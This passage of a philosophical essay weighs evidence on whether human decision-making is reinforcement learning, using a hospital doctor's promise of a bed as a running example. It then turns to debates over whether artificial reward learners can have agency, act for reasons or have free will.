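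Memory and habit can together look like RL, although neither process learns values. Suppose a person presses the first button for a new symbol and gets it wrong. She remembers the mistake, tries the second button and gets it right. The next few times she sees the symbol, she presses the second button because she remembers that it worked. Each press also strengthens the habit, and with enough repetition the habit produces the right answer even after she has forgotten the first success. Reward has acted only through memory, but an observer sees a rewarded response becoming steadily more frequent, as Thorndike's law of effect describes.

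The accounts predict different behavior when there are too many symbols to remember. Suppose an RL learner initially values every button at 0.50 and has a learning rate of 0.2. After an error, the value of the button she pressed falls to 0.40, so she should avoid it next time. On Collins's account, the same press slightly strengthens the habit of pressing that button, and if the person has forgotten the error, nothing counteracts the habit. When there were many symbols, participants did not avoid their earlier errors, contrary to what standard RL predicts.

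This finding doesn't rule out every RL model, because a learner that updates after successes and ignores failures would also fail to avoid its errors. But such a learner would be no more likely to repeat an old error than to press a button it had never tried, whereas a habit would favour the old error. How often people repeat particular mistakes is therefore better evidence than their overall accuracy, which many kinds of learner could match.

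Other work suggests that simple RL models leave out much of the memory people use to learn from rewards. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 862 people who played an online game. On each trial a player pressed one of four keys and won between 1 and 100 points. The points for each key drifted over 150 trials, so players had to keep track of which key was best.

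The researchers fitted several models to 80% of the players and tested them on other players. The best RL model predicted 60.6% of the new players' choices, compared with 25% for guessing. They then kept that model's structure, in which each key has one stored value, but replaced its equations with neural networks that could learn any update rule. Accuracy was 60.8%, which was not a significant improvement. A recurrent neural network, which could keep a much richer record of past trials, reached 68.3%. A better formula for updating values would therefore not have closed the gap, because the model would still reduce each key's past to a single number. A key that has given about 50 points every time and a key that has swung between 20 and 80 can end up with similar stored values, even though a player may well remember that the second key sometimes gave 80.

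Eckstein and her colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the whole class of models that update a reward prediction step by step. That class includes the simple chest-pain system, but not learners that plan or keep detailed memories of past cases. The network's higher score does not explain how people choose, since a network can predict behaviour through a process quite unlike the brain's. The players did pursue reward, since they earned far more than they would have by choosing at random.

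These results give some independent support to Collins's idea of a habit that doesn't depend on outcomes. The best RL model in the key-pressing game needed a separate part that learned from players' actions without information about points. Daw and his colleagues had also found that people tended to repeat their previous choice regardless of reward. Both results show that repetition has its own influence on choices, though neither shows that habit and working memory can replace RL entirely.

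Collins's work may not support the claim that people are more than reinforcement learners in the sense philosophers care about. Her alternative to reinforcement learning (RL) combines a small memory that fades with a habit that is unaffected by success or failure. The habit is closer to the second of Thorndike's laws, that repetition strengthens connections, than to anything a philosopher would call self-government. Evidence against RL supports the existence of some higher ability only if the experiment shows people using that ability.

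### Value as a common currency

Chandra Sripada, who works in philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, defends the opposing view, that people are RL agents, in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025). His later paper, *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026), builds on the neuroeconomists' claim that the brain compares options on a common scale. He argues that the scale must represent both which option is better and by how much. A person can then weigh very different things, such as money against safety or leisure against a promise. He makes this claim for a broad range of decisions and allows that there may be exceptions.

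His first line of evidence is that value-based RL models have succeeded across attention, working memory, the control of action and other areas. Second, brain scans show that activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, rises with the expected value of what people are offered. The same regions respond to food, attractive faces, money, social gains and moral outcomes, and their activity helps predict how people will trade these goods against one another. Third, some of the most successful models of choice between complex options, such as cars that differ in cost, safety and style, assume that people can add up different kinds of advantages.

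Sripada's remaining argument, which he calls "How else?", is theoretical. Without a common currency (a single scale for valuing all goods), a person would need separate rules for trading each good against every other. With 10 goods there are 45 pairs, and with 100 there are 4,950, before counting different amounts of each. She would also have to revise many of those rules whenever one good became less useful to her. With a common currency, she would revise only that good's value. This makes a common currency a sensible design, but we can't conclude from this that the brain has one, because evolution may have produced something cruder.

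In a 2021 paper, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv dispute the neural evidence and consider the possibility that the brain does not represent value in this sense at all. Many neurons are more active when people face options they value, but this correlation can arise in other ways. For example, people pay more attention to things they want, so the activity of a neuron that responds to attention will also correlate with value.

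They also point out that some RL algorithms learn a policy directly, such as the method that makes a language model's better answers more probable. Someone who learns rock-paper-scissors this way may end up playing each move a third of the time, and those probabilities aren't estimates of what any move is worth. Sripada replies that a common currency is still used, but during learning. Rewards of different kinds are combined into a total, which determines which tendencies grow stronger. The decision itself then needs no comparison of values.

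That answer is fair for the algorithm, but it changes what the view implies about a person. Suppose the doctor learned to admit certain patients in this way. When she meets the next one, her brain need not weigh a heart attack against a night in hospital. That weighing took place over hundreds of earlier cases and left her with a tendency to admit such patients.

Sripada proposes a similar solution for cases where two systems in the brain disagree. For example, a planning system might value option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a learned policy simply selects B. These outputs have no common scale, so he suggests that the brain treats the systems as sources of advice and compares how accurate, fast and effortful each has been. In support of this, Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found that people plan more when accuracy earns them more, but only in tasks where planning improves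 accuracy. If people simply thought harder whenever the stakes were high, they would have planned more in both kinds of task.

Sripada makes the same argument about heuristics, or shortcuts for choosing. Someone buying a car may compare only safety, then price if the cars are equally safe, without calculating an overall value for any of them. But Sripada cites work by Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths suggesting that people learn which shortcut to use by tracking how well each has worked for them and how much time it took. Value would then explain why the buyer uses this shortcut, even if it plays little part in which car she picks.

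Each reply is plausible on its own, but together they make the view harder to refute, because whenever critics find a choice made without comparing values, a defender can look for values in the person's training or choice of method. Sripada does accept that the view would be false in any area where strong evidence showed that people choose by fixed rules, rankings or another method without a common scale. One such method he lists is a habit that selects actions by how often the person has performed them, which is very nearly Collins's second process. If Collins's account is right, simple learning from feedback may be one of the exceptions, although Sripada cites recent work in which value-free models do not easily explain important results.

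The two researchers also test different things. In Collins's tasks, every symbol has a right answer and there is only one kind of success, so participants have nothing to trade off. Her results bear on how people learn which action works, but have little bearing on how someone chooses between a better-paid job and living near their parents, the kind of choice a common currency is supposed to explain.

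For choices like that one, the most direct challenge comes from Walasek and Brown's *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which suggests that there is no universal scale and that people can compare options only in relation to a narrower "covering value", which may reflect their current goals or state. The doctor could compare a hospital bed with a patient's safety as parts of good care without having a scale that also ranks both against her summer holiday. Brain imaging of moral choice gives mixed evidence on a single currency. In one experiment, different regions tracked the value people placed on human lives and on money, which counts against a single currency for everything people care about. In another, separate regions handled emotional and utilitarian reactions to moral problems, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combined them into an overall value, which fits a single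 currency for moral judgements.

Sripada himself calls it an open empirical question whether people are RL agents. The evidence supports the more limited claim that reward and prediction errors influence human choice, and that people often act as if they were comparing options on one scale. It remains unsettled whether a single mechanism produces all of this, and the key-pressing results make it unlikely that the simplest version of RL does.

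### From button presses to the ward

A doctor deciding about chest pain gets slower and less complete feedback than the participants in these experiments. Players in the key-pressing game saw their points almost at once and could try again seconds later. The doctor may wait thirty days to learn whether a discharge was safe, and often she never finds out, because the patient recovers quietly or goes to another hospital. When she never learns the outcome, she has no final reward with which to correct her prediction, so much of what she knows must have come from other sources, such as teaching, reading and discussion with colleagues. A sceptic could reply that approval from teachers rewarded her along the way, but none of these experiments measured that kind of reward.

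The tasks also remove the knowledge the doctor relies on most. Daw and his colleagues chose Tibetan characters because they meant nothing to the participants, whereas the doctor knows what a blocked artery does to the heart and why a blood test taken too early can miss the damage. Clearer instructions made people in the two-step task more model-based, which is some reason to expect that an expert who understands her problem will plan more. This extrapolates from a game to a profession, and it could fail for routine cases she has handled many times.

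Working memory limits probably carry over better. A doctor looking after a dozen patients has less attention for each. If Collins's account extends to her, under pressure she should fall back on what she usually does with such patients, and recent bad outcomes should affect her less on busy nights than on quiet ones. Researchers could test this prediction with hospital records, but an experiment with symbols and buttons cannot establish it.

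In the laboratory, the experimenter decides what counts as reward by handing out points or money. Outside it, reward has to meet two competing demands, as de Font Reaulx points out in slides from a 2026 talk. It should be simple enough to correspond to signals that people are born with, and it should be something a person is really trying to achieve. "The patient is well after thirty days" meets the second demand but not the first. Juice given to a thirsty monkey meets both, which is one reason the dopamine recordings are so clear.

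The experiments also fix the goal in advance. A participant can learn which key earns the most points and plan a route to the better screen, but she cannot decide within the task that points are the wrong thing to pursue. The doctor can ask whether her hospital puts too much weight on empty beds, and refuse to let that influence her. Because the tasks never offer such a choice, they cannot show whether reward learning would explain it.

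## Abilities said to set human choice apart

A doctor who refuses to let an empty bed influence her is judging one of the aims her hospital has given her. Philosophers have long described the ability to judge one's aims, along with several other abilities, as what separates a person from a creature driven by its appetites. Most of them weren't thinking about reinforcement learning, so testing their claims against it requires working out what a reward learner would do in the cases they describe.

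This section uses one example throughout. In the morning, the doctor promises a frightened patient a bed for the night, whatever the second blood test shows. By evening, the test has come back normal. In hospital, the patient has a 0.95 chance of staying well, but using the bed subtracts 0.20, so admission scores 0.75. At home, his chance is 0.90 and nothing is subtracted, so discharge scores 0.90. The doctor keeps the promise even though discharge now scores 0.15 higher.

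A designer could get the same decision from the chest-pain system by subtracting 0.25 whenever it sends home someone who was promised a bed. Discharge then scores 0.65, and the system admits him. This agreement shows little, because a designer who already knows the decision can always find a reward that fits it. A better test is what each would do if the patient changed his mind, if beds became more expensive, or if someone offered to take away the motive for keeping promises.

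### "Implemented by" and "nothing but"

Reward learning implements an ability if it is the brain process by which people exercise that ability. The claim that the ability is nothing but reward learning is much stronger, because it means that a full account of rewards, values and updates would leave nothing else to explain. A pocket calculator adds by switching voltages, so the voltages implement addition. But if a faulty calculator answers 13 to 7 + 5, a list of its voltages explains that answer just as well as a working calculator's voltages explain 12, and it takes arithmetic to explain why 12 is right. Similarly, reward learning might produce the doctor's decision without showing whether her promise was a good reason for it.

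Haas defends what she calls a weaker thesis, that the mind constantly rates things as better or worse and that these ratings guide what people perceive, remember and choose. On this view, valuation adds to thinking rather than replacing it. She rejects two stronger theses. The first holds that valuation guides every selection the mind makes. A single counterexample would refute it, and she expects some to exist because evolution produces messy minds. The second holds that people have the beliefs and memories they do because of what they value, which she rejects as unfalsifiable. She reads the hypothesis that reward is enough as going further in another direction, by claiming that intelligent processes simply are reward maximisation.

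### Endorsing or rejecting one's own desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people are distinctive in having desires about their desires. He accepted that other animals also have desires and make choices, and that some even seem to deliberate. One of his examples is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it. The doctor may have no wish to take the drug, and may even make sure that he can't. Frankfurt thought that being a person requires something more, which he called a second-order volition: wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

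Frankfurt illustrated the idea with three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. A wanton may be intelligent, feel torn and reason carefully about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants the craving to drive him. All three take the drug. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, notes that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do, but differ in whether their actions express the self. A theory that explained only self-control would miss this difference.

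Suppose the doctor could take a pill that removed her reluctance to break promises. The equivalent for the system is an offer to delete the penalty of 0.25. A learner that tries to maximize its future reward should accept, because it would then break the promise by discharging the patient and collect 0.90 instead of 0.75. A planner that evaluates the future with its present reward function should refuse, because it can predict that it would break the promise without the penalty, an outcome its present function values at only 0.65. This planner preserves its motive much as the willing addict does, although it has no desires about its desires.

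The resemblance ends when the motive does not affect the outcome. Suppose an administrator will enforce the promise, so that the patient gets his bed whether or not the doctor takes the pill. The planner scores 0.75 either way, so it ranks neither option above the other. The doctor may still refuse the pill because she wants to be someone who keeps her word out of regard for the patient.

Reward learning can be extended to cover this too. On Haas's account, reward and value can attach to a person's own feelings and moods as well as to objects and actions, and she cites evidence that the brain's reward system takes part in forming second-order preferences. Like the RL textbooks, she also counts mental acts among the actions a learner can learn to choose. On that view, people direct attention and mental effort according to what they expect to gain. The unwilling addict could learn to look away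 from things that remind him of the drug, and the doctor could learn not to dwell on the bed count. Such control is often indirect. Haas thinks that in many cases people cannot change their motivational states directly from within, because past rewards have already shaped them, which fits the case of the unwilling addict.

Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so adding one to a conflict between two desires doesn't explain why either has a better claim to be what the person really wants. A reward for having the right motives faces the same objection, because it is only one more term in the total reward. Frankfurt's own answer was that someone can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises about whether she wants to want it. A reward learner might contain a value that has settled in this way, but a value can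 also stop changing because nothing has disturbed it lately, which is hardly a commitment.

David Velleman looked for a motive that an agent could never disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele replied that no desire can fill the agent's role, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. For Mele, the agent is the human being who acts. If he is right, the reward theorist need not find a special value in the doctor's brain that represents her, but must still explain how a motive she endorses differs from one she merely has.

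Frankfurt thought it conceivable that forces beyond a person's control determine that she is free to want what she wants to want. His view therefore allows that reward learning could implement second-order volitions. But he denied that a list of first-order desires and their strengths could fully describe a person, since the list would describe a wanton, who has no second-order volitions, equally well.

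### Reasons and a law one gives oneself

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the same price as everyone else. Duty requires this, but Kant gives the shopkeeper no moral credit if he does it only because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. Kant called a will autonomous when it gives itself the law it acts on, and heteronomous when it takes its rule from something else it wants. For example, someone who avoids lying only to protect her reputation has no objection to a lie that nobody will discover.

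Unlike the shopkeeper, a reward learner can pursue a kept promise as an end, rather than for the sake of the reward. The penalty of 0.25 in its reward function makes the broken promise itself count as a bad outcome, whereas a person avoids a fine because she wants the money for something else.

The Kantian complaint has to be about where the rule came from and what justifies it. A designer chose the figure of 0.25, and the system's calculations don't test whether that choice was right. Kant would have the doctor ask whether she could will that everyone in her position break promises whenever doing so saved a bed. If they did, no patient would believe such a promise, so making one would be pointless. A model-based learner may seem to apply the same test when it predicts how a broken promise would affect patients' trust, but a single secret breach tonight might not affect trust at all. Kant's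 test applies to the rule, so its result doesn't depend on whether anyone finds out.

Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, holds that a person acts for a reason only if she recognises some consideration as a reason and this recognition moves her. On this view, if the doctor's beliefs and desires merely caused her to reserve the bed, the action would not properly be hers. Peter Railton pointed out in 2004 that this account seems to lead to a regress. If letting a reason guide you is something you do for a reason, you must first recognise that further reason and let it guide you, and so on.

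In *Normative Guidance, Evaluative Guidance, and Skill*, Railton (2021) tries to stop the regress with evaluation, which can guide an action without being a further action. His example is an expert mountain biker who has a mental model of how pedal pressure and body weight affect the bike's speed and path. She can use the same model whether she wants to ride smoothly, ride wildly, or finish just behind a friend who needs encouragement after a bad fall. Since the model doesn't determine which of these to aim for, she also needs something that assigns value to the results.

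According to Railton, a norm guides someone who has taken it as a goal or ideal. She notices when she is departing from it, feels some discomfort, and knows how to correct it. She minds the departure even if it has no bad consequences. People who have taken on a role in a joint task feel this pressure against letting the others down, even when they would benefit from doing so.

This describes the doctor quite well. She feels uneasy about the promise when she sees the evening figures, before she has thought of any argument. In RL terms the reward is intrinsic, because it comes from her own evaluation of what she is doing and not from anything the hospital gives her.

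Railton also doubts that people must consciously adopt a rule before it can guide them as a norm. People follow rules of conversation that they could not state, and treat breaking them as a mistake. He cites studies in which three- and four-year-olds may go along with an adult's arbitrary but harmless rule, yet often resist a harmful one despite the adult's disapproval, explaining that it would hurt someone or be unfair. If adult approval were their only reward, we would expect them to obey both rules. The children appear to have a standard of their own that they never consciously adopted.

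Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, argues that people can acquire such standards through general-purpose learning, without an inborn moral faculty. Part of his evidence is that after a rat has explored a maze, its resting brain reactivates the routes and begins to construct short cuts the rat has never taken, even with no new reward. Railton infers that minds are intrinsically motivated to simulate possibilities. He argues that if people also simulate what it is like to be someone else, they can learn to care about harm and benefit from points of view other than their own. The maze studies support the claim about simulating possibilities much better than the claim about learning to care.

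Hochstetter and Wong (2017), in *Affective Control of Action*, object that Railton gives too large a role to the affective system, the brain systems for emotion and reward, because acting for a reason also requires the motor system and executive control. Emotions can influence behaviour without supplying an evaluation that directs it, as when a threat makes someone freeze and slows the heart. More fundamentally, they argue that identifying one cause of an action doesn't explain how the agent controls it, an objection close to Korsgaard's original worry.

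Other critics question how far to trust the intuitions this learning produces. Greene (2017) does not fundamentally disagree with Railton about the strengths and limits of affective learning, but he is less optimistic about the intuitions it supports. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that even if intuitions come from sophisticated learning, philosophers who rely on them must still show that those intuitions are trustworthy. If the doctor had trained among colleagues who laughed at promises to patients, the same learning process might have left her with no unease.

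Railton can reply that she would then have learned badly. He thinks learning can succeed or fail, and he lists standards that different moral theories share, such as impartiality, consistency and concern for harm. These standards apply to a learner whether or not she has been rewarded for meeting them. He accepts that this kind of learning implements acting for a reason, but his standards commit him to denying that acting for a reason is only reward learning.

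Kant thought that someone with full knowledge of a man's motives and circumstances could predict his conduct as reliably as an eclipse. He still held the man free, because he took natural causes to govern actions only as they appear to us. Korsgaard asks her readers to imagine knowing that a device in their brain is programming all their movements today. They would still have to decide what to do. On both views, reward learning could implement the doctor's choice, but that fact could not replace her reasons, because she cannot decide whether to keep her promise by working out what her brain is about to do.

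Julian Nida-Rümelin seems to deny both claims. In *Digital humanism*, an interview published by bidt, the Bavarian research institute he helps to direct, he says that people author their own lives, which makes them free and responsible. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld discuss a scene from the *Matrix* films in which the Oracle assumes that people, like birds, run on programs. They reply that people reflect and can act on good reasons, and that this ability is the essence of human freedom and responsibility. They see the idea that someone could predict every action before any deliberation, even if only as probabilities, as a threat to this ability. An RL policy can supply such probabilities, so on their view reward learning could not even implement the doctor's choice.

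But predicting a choice doesn't have to make deliberation useless. A nurse may be sure in the afternoon that the doctor will keep her word, because he has worked with her for years and knows how she will think about it when the time comes. If she stopped thinking that way, his prediction would be wrong. The argument is strong against the stimulus processor but weaker against a learner that plans, because predicting that learner's choice requires taking its planning into account.

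### Keeping plans and promises

Michael Bratman has argued since the 1980s that intentions play a role that desires and beliefs cannot. An intention settles whether to do something, so the agent can start working out how, whereas a desire is only one consideration among others. Once the doctor has promised the bed, she spends the afternoon finding a ward with space and telling the night staff. If she reconsidered the promise with every new test result, she would get little done, and nobody could make plans that depended on hers.

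*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, disputes this on the basis of RL. It argues that a model-based learner simulates actions and their results together, so it chooses ends and means at the same time, and its intention can at best form during planning. The evidence comes from choice experiments like the two-step task.

Such experiments show how people choose when they have made no commitments. Each trial starts afresh, no one else relies on the player's last choice, and abandoning a plan has little consequence. Bratman's account is mainly about what happens after a commitment, which these experiments barely test.

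RL does have something closer to an intention, called an option, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999. An option bundles many small actions so that a learner can choose them all at once, as a person chooses to get a drink without first choosing each movement of her arm. A learner that follows an option to its end is much like the doctor in the afternoon, with only the details left to decide. But the usual argument for sticking to an option is that recalculating takes time and effort. By evening the doctor has the new figures and can see at a glance that 0.90 is more than 0.75, so saving effort can't be her reason for keeping the promise.

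Cushman (2013) applies the contrast between model-free and model-based learning to moral judgement, which suggests another way to explain her behaviour. From years of seeing disappointed patients, the doctor may have learned a strongly negative value for breaking a promise. She would then hold back even when the expected outcome of breaking one is good.

Suppose the patient then tells the doctor that he would rather sleep at home after all. The stored value would still count against discharge, but the doctor sees immediately that she is free to let him go. A learner that weighs only his health and the cost of the bed would also discharge him, but it would have done so just as readily before he spoke, when that meant breaking the promise. To match the doctor in both situations, a learner has to track whether the promise still stands and who can cancel it. A good enough model could include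 this, and it would then represent that she owes the bed to this patient, which a bare penalty leaves out. Bratman's theory of intention doesn't capture that on its own either, because people may revise their own plans when circumstances change, but only the patient can release the doctor from her promise.

She also has to remember it at the right time. Haas cites evidence that people are better at remembering a planned task when they will be paid for it. Many studies find that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the reward system, have trouble forming and starting such intentions, though some do not. This supports the view that reward learning is part of how people keep promises. In a talk described in Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), Amitai Shenhav doubts that stored habits would be enough. Even brushing one's teeth involves several goals at once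 and interruptions no one could have prepared for, and an evening on a hospital ward involves many more.

Bratman later added self-governing policies, or settled decisions about which desires to treat as reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks such policies can represent the agent's own standpoint partly because they support her identity over time. The doctor might have a policy of not counting savings on beds against a promise. Such a policy differs from a large penalty for breaking promises. If a crowded winter raises the cost of a bed to 0.50, the system with the penalty scores admission at 0.45 and discharge at 0.65, so it breaks the promise. The doctor ignores the cost and keeps her promise, although she might still give the bed to a woman having a heart attack.

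A designer could copy the policy by removing the penalty for using a bed when the patient has been promised one, and the system's choices would again match the doctor's. The system would still lack the ability, included in Bratman's account, to re-examine and revise such a policy. The doctor may come to think that she promises beds too readily. To do the same, the system would need a way to assess its own reward function and a standard to assess it by.

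Bratman holds that an intention is more than a combination of desires and beliefs, so he would also deny that it is merely the option with the highest value at the moment. He doesn't deny that a learning mechanism could implement intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the defenders of a causal theory, which says that a being can act intentionally if its mental states cause its movements in the right way. A brain that learns from reward could meet that condition.

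### Having something at stake

Suppose the doctor gives the bed to the woman with the heart attack. The doctor thinks the decision was right but still feels bad about it, and she tells the other patient herself and apologises. In the system's calculation, the woman's need outweighs the penalty of 0.25 and nothing remains to be done. The doctor's regret suggests that the broken promise matters to her in a way the calculation leaves out.

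John Haugeland, a philosopher of mind, complained in 1979 that classical computers "don't give a damn". Haas thinks this is basically right and tries to explain what giving a damn involves. On her account, minds care by assessing how things are going in relation to their goals, which can range from survival to getting coffee. This assessment affects people well before they make a decision. When experimenters show a different picture to each eye, people see the pictures alternately, and they tend to see a picture associated with reward first or for longer. If one picture is associated with punishment, the other tends to dominate.

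Such an account can include regret and apology. Railton lists seeking forgiveness among the ways people respond when they have fallen short of a norm. A learner could therefore assign a high value to apologising after it breaks a promise, even one it was right to break.

Haas applies her view to people who seem not to care about others in this way. She suggests that psychopathy is a disorder of valuation, perhaps an inability to predict bad outcomes or to learn from them, rather than a disorder of empathy, as it is commonly explained. If so, people with psychopathic traits should also make poor decisions about money, and some studies find that they do worse at a gambling game played with cards. This is some evidence of a problem with valuation, but someone could have this problem and also lack empathy.

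None of this shows that a stake has to be felt. Haas describes valuation as a mechanism that operates below the level of a person's own thoughts and experiences, although she thinks it very likely contributes to them. An example Warren Quinn published in 1993 suggests that such a mechanism isn't enough to give someone a reason to act. Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across but feels no attraction to doing so, and thought this disposition gave the man no reason to turn one on. A reinforcement learner rewarded for turning on radios would have the same disposition. Some philosophers conclude that desires give people reasons only because they involve feelings of attraction or aversion. If they are right, the doctor's unease is part of her reason for keeping the promise.

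The promise is a counterexample to the idea that all reasons work this way. If the doctor were so exhausted by evening that she felt nothing, she would still have a reason to keep her word, because the patient would still be relying on what she told him. Feeling may help her notice that reason and act on it, but it doesn't create it. Quinn's man seems to go wrong because he sees nothing good about having the radios on, and a strong urge to reach for the switch might not change that.

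Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that a purely mechanistic picture of the mind is incompatible with qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red. Haas claims that mechanism explains more than they would allow, but not that valuation accounts for everything in a person's inner life. Reward learning could plausibly implement the part of the doctor's regret that holds her attention and leads her to apologise. Her behaviour can't show whether reward learning also explains why regret feels like anything, because a doctor with the same valuations but no feelings would give away the same bed and make the same apology.

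## Whether an artificial system can be autonomous

If reward learning can implement much of what the doctor does when she keeps her promise, an artificial reward learner might be able to do the same. Engineers call the chest-pain system autonomous when it discharges patients without help. Philosophers disagree about what such a system would need in order to govern itself. Some think a system that plans how to reach a goal acts for reasons, and others think only a living thing could be responsible for what it does.

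### Goals, plans and reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) takes the least demanding view. He argues that artificial RL systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that plan ahead using a model of their environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. Such a planner acts on facts that, given its goals, count in favour of its actions. The chest-pain planner did this when it discharged a patient because of the infection on the ward.

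The words "given its goals" limit what Butlin's argument shows. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded only empty beds, the planner would have a good reason, in Butlin's sense, to send home a man having a heart attack.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that Butlin has described only a stronger form of goal pursuit. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain also calculates the results of possible movements, and she can neither reflect on those calculations nor experience them. If such calculations were enough, the brain's motor system would be acting for reasons. Dung gives planning with a model a place in a broader account, in which agency varies along five dimensions:

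- Goal-directedness: the system aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them. At a higher level, it calculates the value of each action from its likely results, as a model-based learner does.
- Autonomy: the system can start its own behaviour. At a higher level, it relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can develop goals that its designer did not intend.
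- Efficacy: its behaviour affects the world without someone else's help.
- Planning: it has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because they make later ones possible.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons. Having beliefs, together with being able to reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them, is enough for this.

A system can score high on one dimension and low on another, so there may be no answer to which of two systems has more agency overall. The account is useful for describing systems, but not every dimension bears on self-government. If the chest-pain system only recommends discharge and the doctor carries it out, the system has no efficacy on Dung's scale. If it discharges patients while she supervises, it has a little, and if nobody supervises, it has a lot. The hospital could move the system from one end of the scale to the other by changing a setting, without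 altering anything it has learned.

Whether a system starts its own behaviour is also a doubtful test of autonomy, because what prompts a being to act seems to matter less than what it does next. Dung gives the example of ChatGPT, which does nothing until someone types a prompt, whereas animals act without one. But a language-model agent, which can use tools and take many steps, may now keep working long after a single instruction, and a timer could supply that instruction. The doctor is also prompted to act, since she starts work when a patient arrives.

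Intentionality comes closest to what philosophers mean by self-government. Dung's test for beliefs requires information that can combine with different wants, has some internal structure and changes with new evidence. The chest-pain planner meets the first condition because it could use the same knowledge of the infection if its designers changed the price of a bed. It fails the requirement to reflect because it never represents the infection as a reason it might accept or reject. Dung leaves open whether a being could make its reasons its own in some simpler way. He also assumes that acting for reasons does not require consciousness, which he acknowledges is controversial.

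### Choices, alternatives and control

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) requires less reflection than Dung does but uses a stronger term, free will, for the result. His method comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. One can work from its physical make-up (the physical stance), from what it was built to do (the design stance), or from the assumption that it will act on its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Someone playing against a chess program usually does best with the intentional stance, because they can expect the program to protect its queen even if they know nothing about its circuits.

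For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. Many people find this too dependent on the observer. List therefore treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, in the way that a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, although being able to drive doesn't consist in having a licence. He then sets three conditions, which he takes to be necessary and jointly sufficient for free will:

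- Intentional agency: the system can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

The condition about alternatives looks hardest for a computer to meet, because a deterministic program's complete internal state and input allow only one output. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description, so an agent's choice can be open even if the underlying machinery is deterministic. Economists, for example, explain a purchase by assuming that the customer had several options, evaluated them and picked one. This kind of explanation makes no sense without options, so if it is the best explanation of what an AI system does, List thinks there is good reason to accept that the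 system has options.

Some philosophers, including Dennett in some of his work, think free will doesn't require alternatives. Their example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. List answers that Luther could have renounced it, but only by abandoning his values.

A sceptic can accept List's explanations and still resist the conclusion. To explain why the chest-pain planner chose discharge, we have to say that it compared discharge with admission. This requires that the planner represented two options, but not that both were open to it. The same objection applies to explanations of the doctor's choices, so it does not show that she is free in a way the planner isn't.

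A more precise test of causal control is whether a mental state makes the difference to an action. It does if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would act the same way in similar circumstances with it. The planner's representation of the infection meets both conditions. Without it, the planner would have admitted the patient, and with it, the planner would also discharge similar patients. A complete record of the computer's memory would explain the decision less well, because many small changes to that record would have left the decision unchanged.

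For language models, the condition about beliefs is more disputed. Critics call them "stochastic parrots" that produce text fitting statistical patterns, and note that they may contradict themselves when a user rephrases a question. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who reply that accurate beliefs might help a system predict text, so whether models have them is largely an empirical question. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time that held up under different prompts, and that individual artificial neurons encoded coordinates. This is good evidence of something like a map, but researchers would also have to show that changing the map changes what the system does to establish that it is a belief with causal control.

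List does not claim that any current system has free will, and he allows that free will may come in degrees. The philosopher Frank Martela went further in 2025. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he applied the three conditions to two agents built on language models: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft. He concluded that both meet all three conditions, and that we have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them.

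Martela made up the drone and decided what it can do, so it can only illustrate what the definition implies. Voyager is better evidence because it is a real system. Its developers told it to discover as many different things as possible, and its language model proposes each new task based on what it has already collected. Someone who knows Voyager's goal and inventory can probably predict what it will do next better than someone who has only its network's weights.

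Martela says these agents have functional free will, which he distinguishes from physical free will. List avoids the label because it suggests a lesser form of freedom, and he thinks free will is always a property of agents rather than of their physics. Martela says free will is not sufficient for moral responsibility.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List has described only functional autonomy, which amounts to operational autonomy. It holds that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, which in turn requires felt experience and emotions such as guilt. Part of its evidence comes from studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. These studies show how people use the term "free will", but they can't show that revising a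 goal requires feeling anything.

The point about ultimate goals doesn't depend on the point about feeling. The chest-pain planner can meet List's three conditions without ever checking whether its designers set the penalty for using a bed too high.

### The argument that machine goals are borrowed

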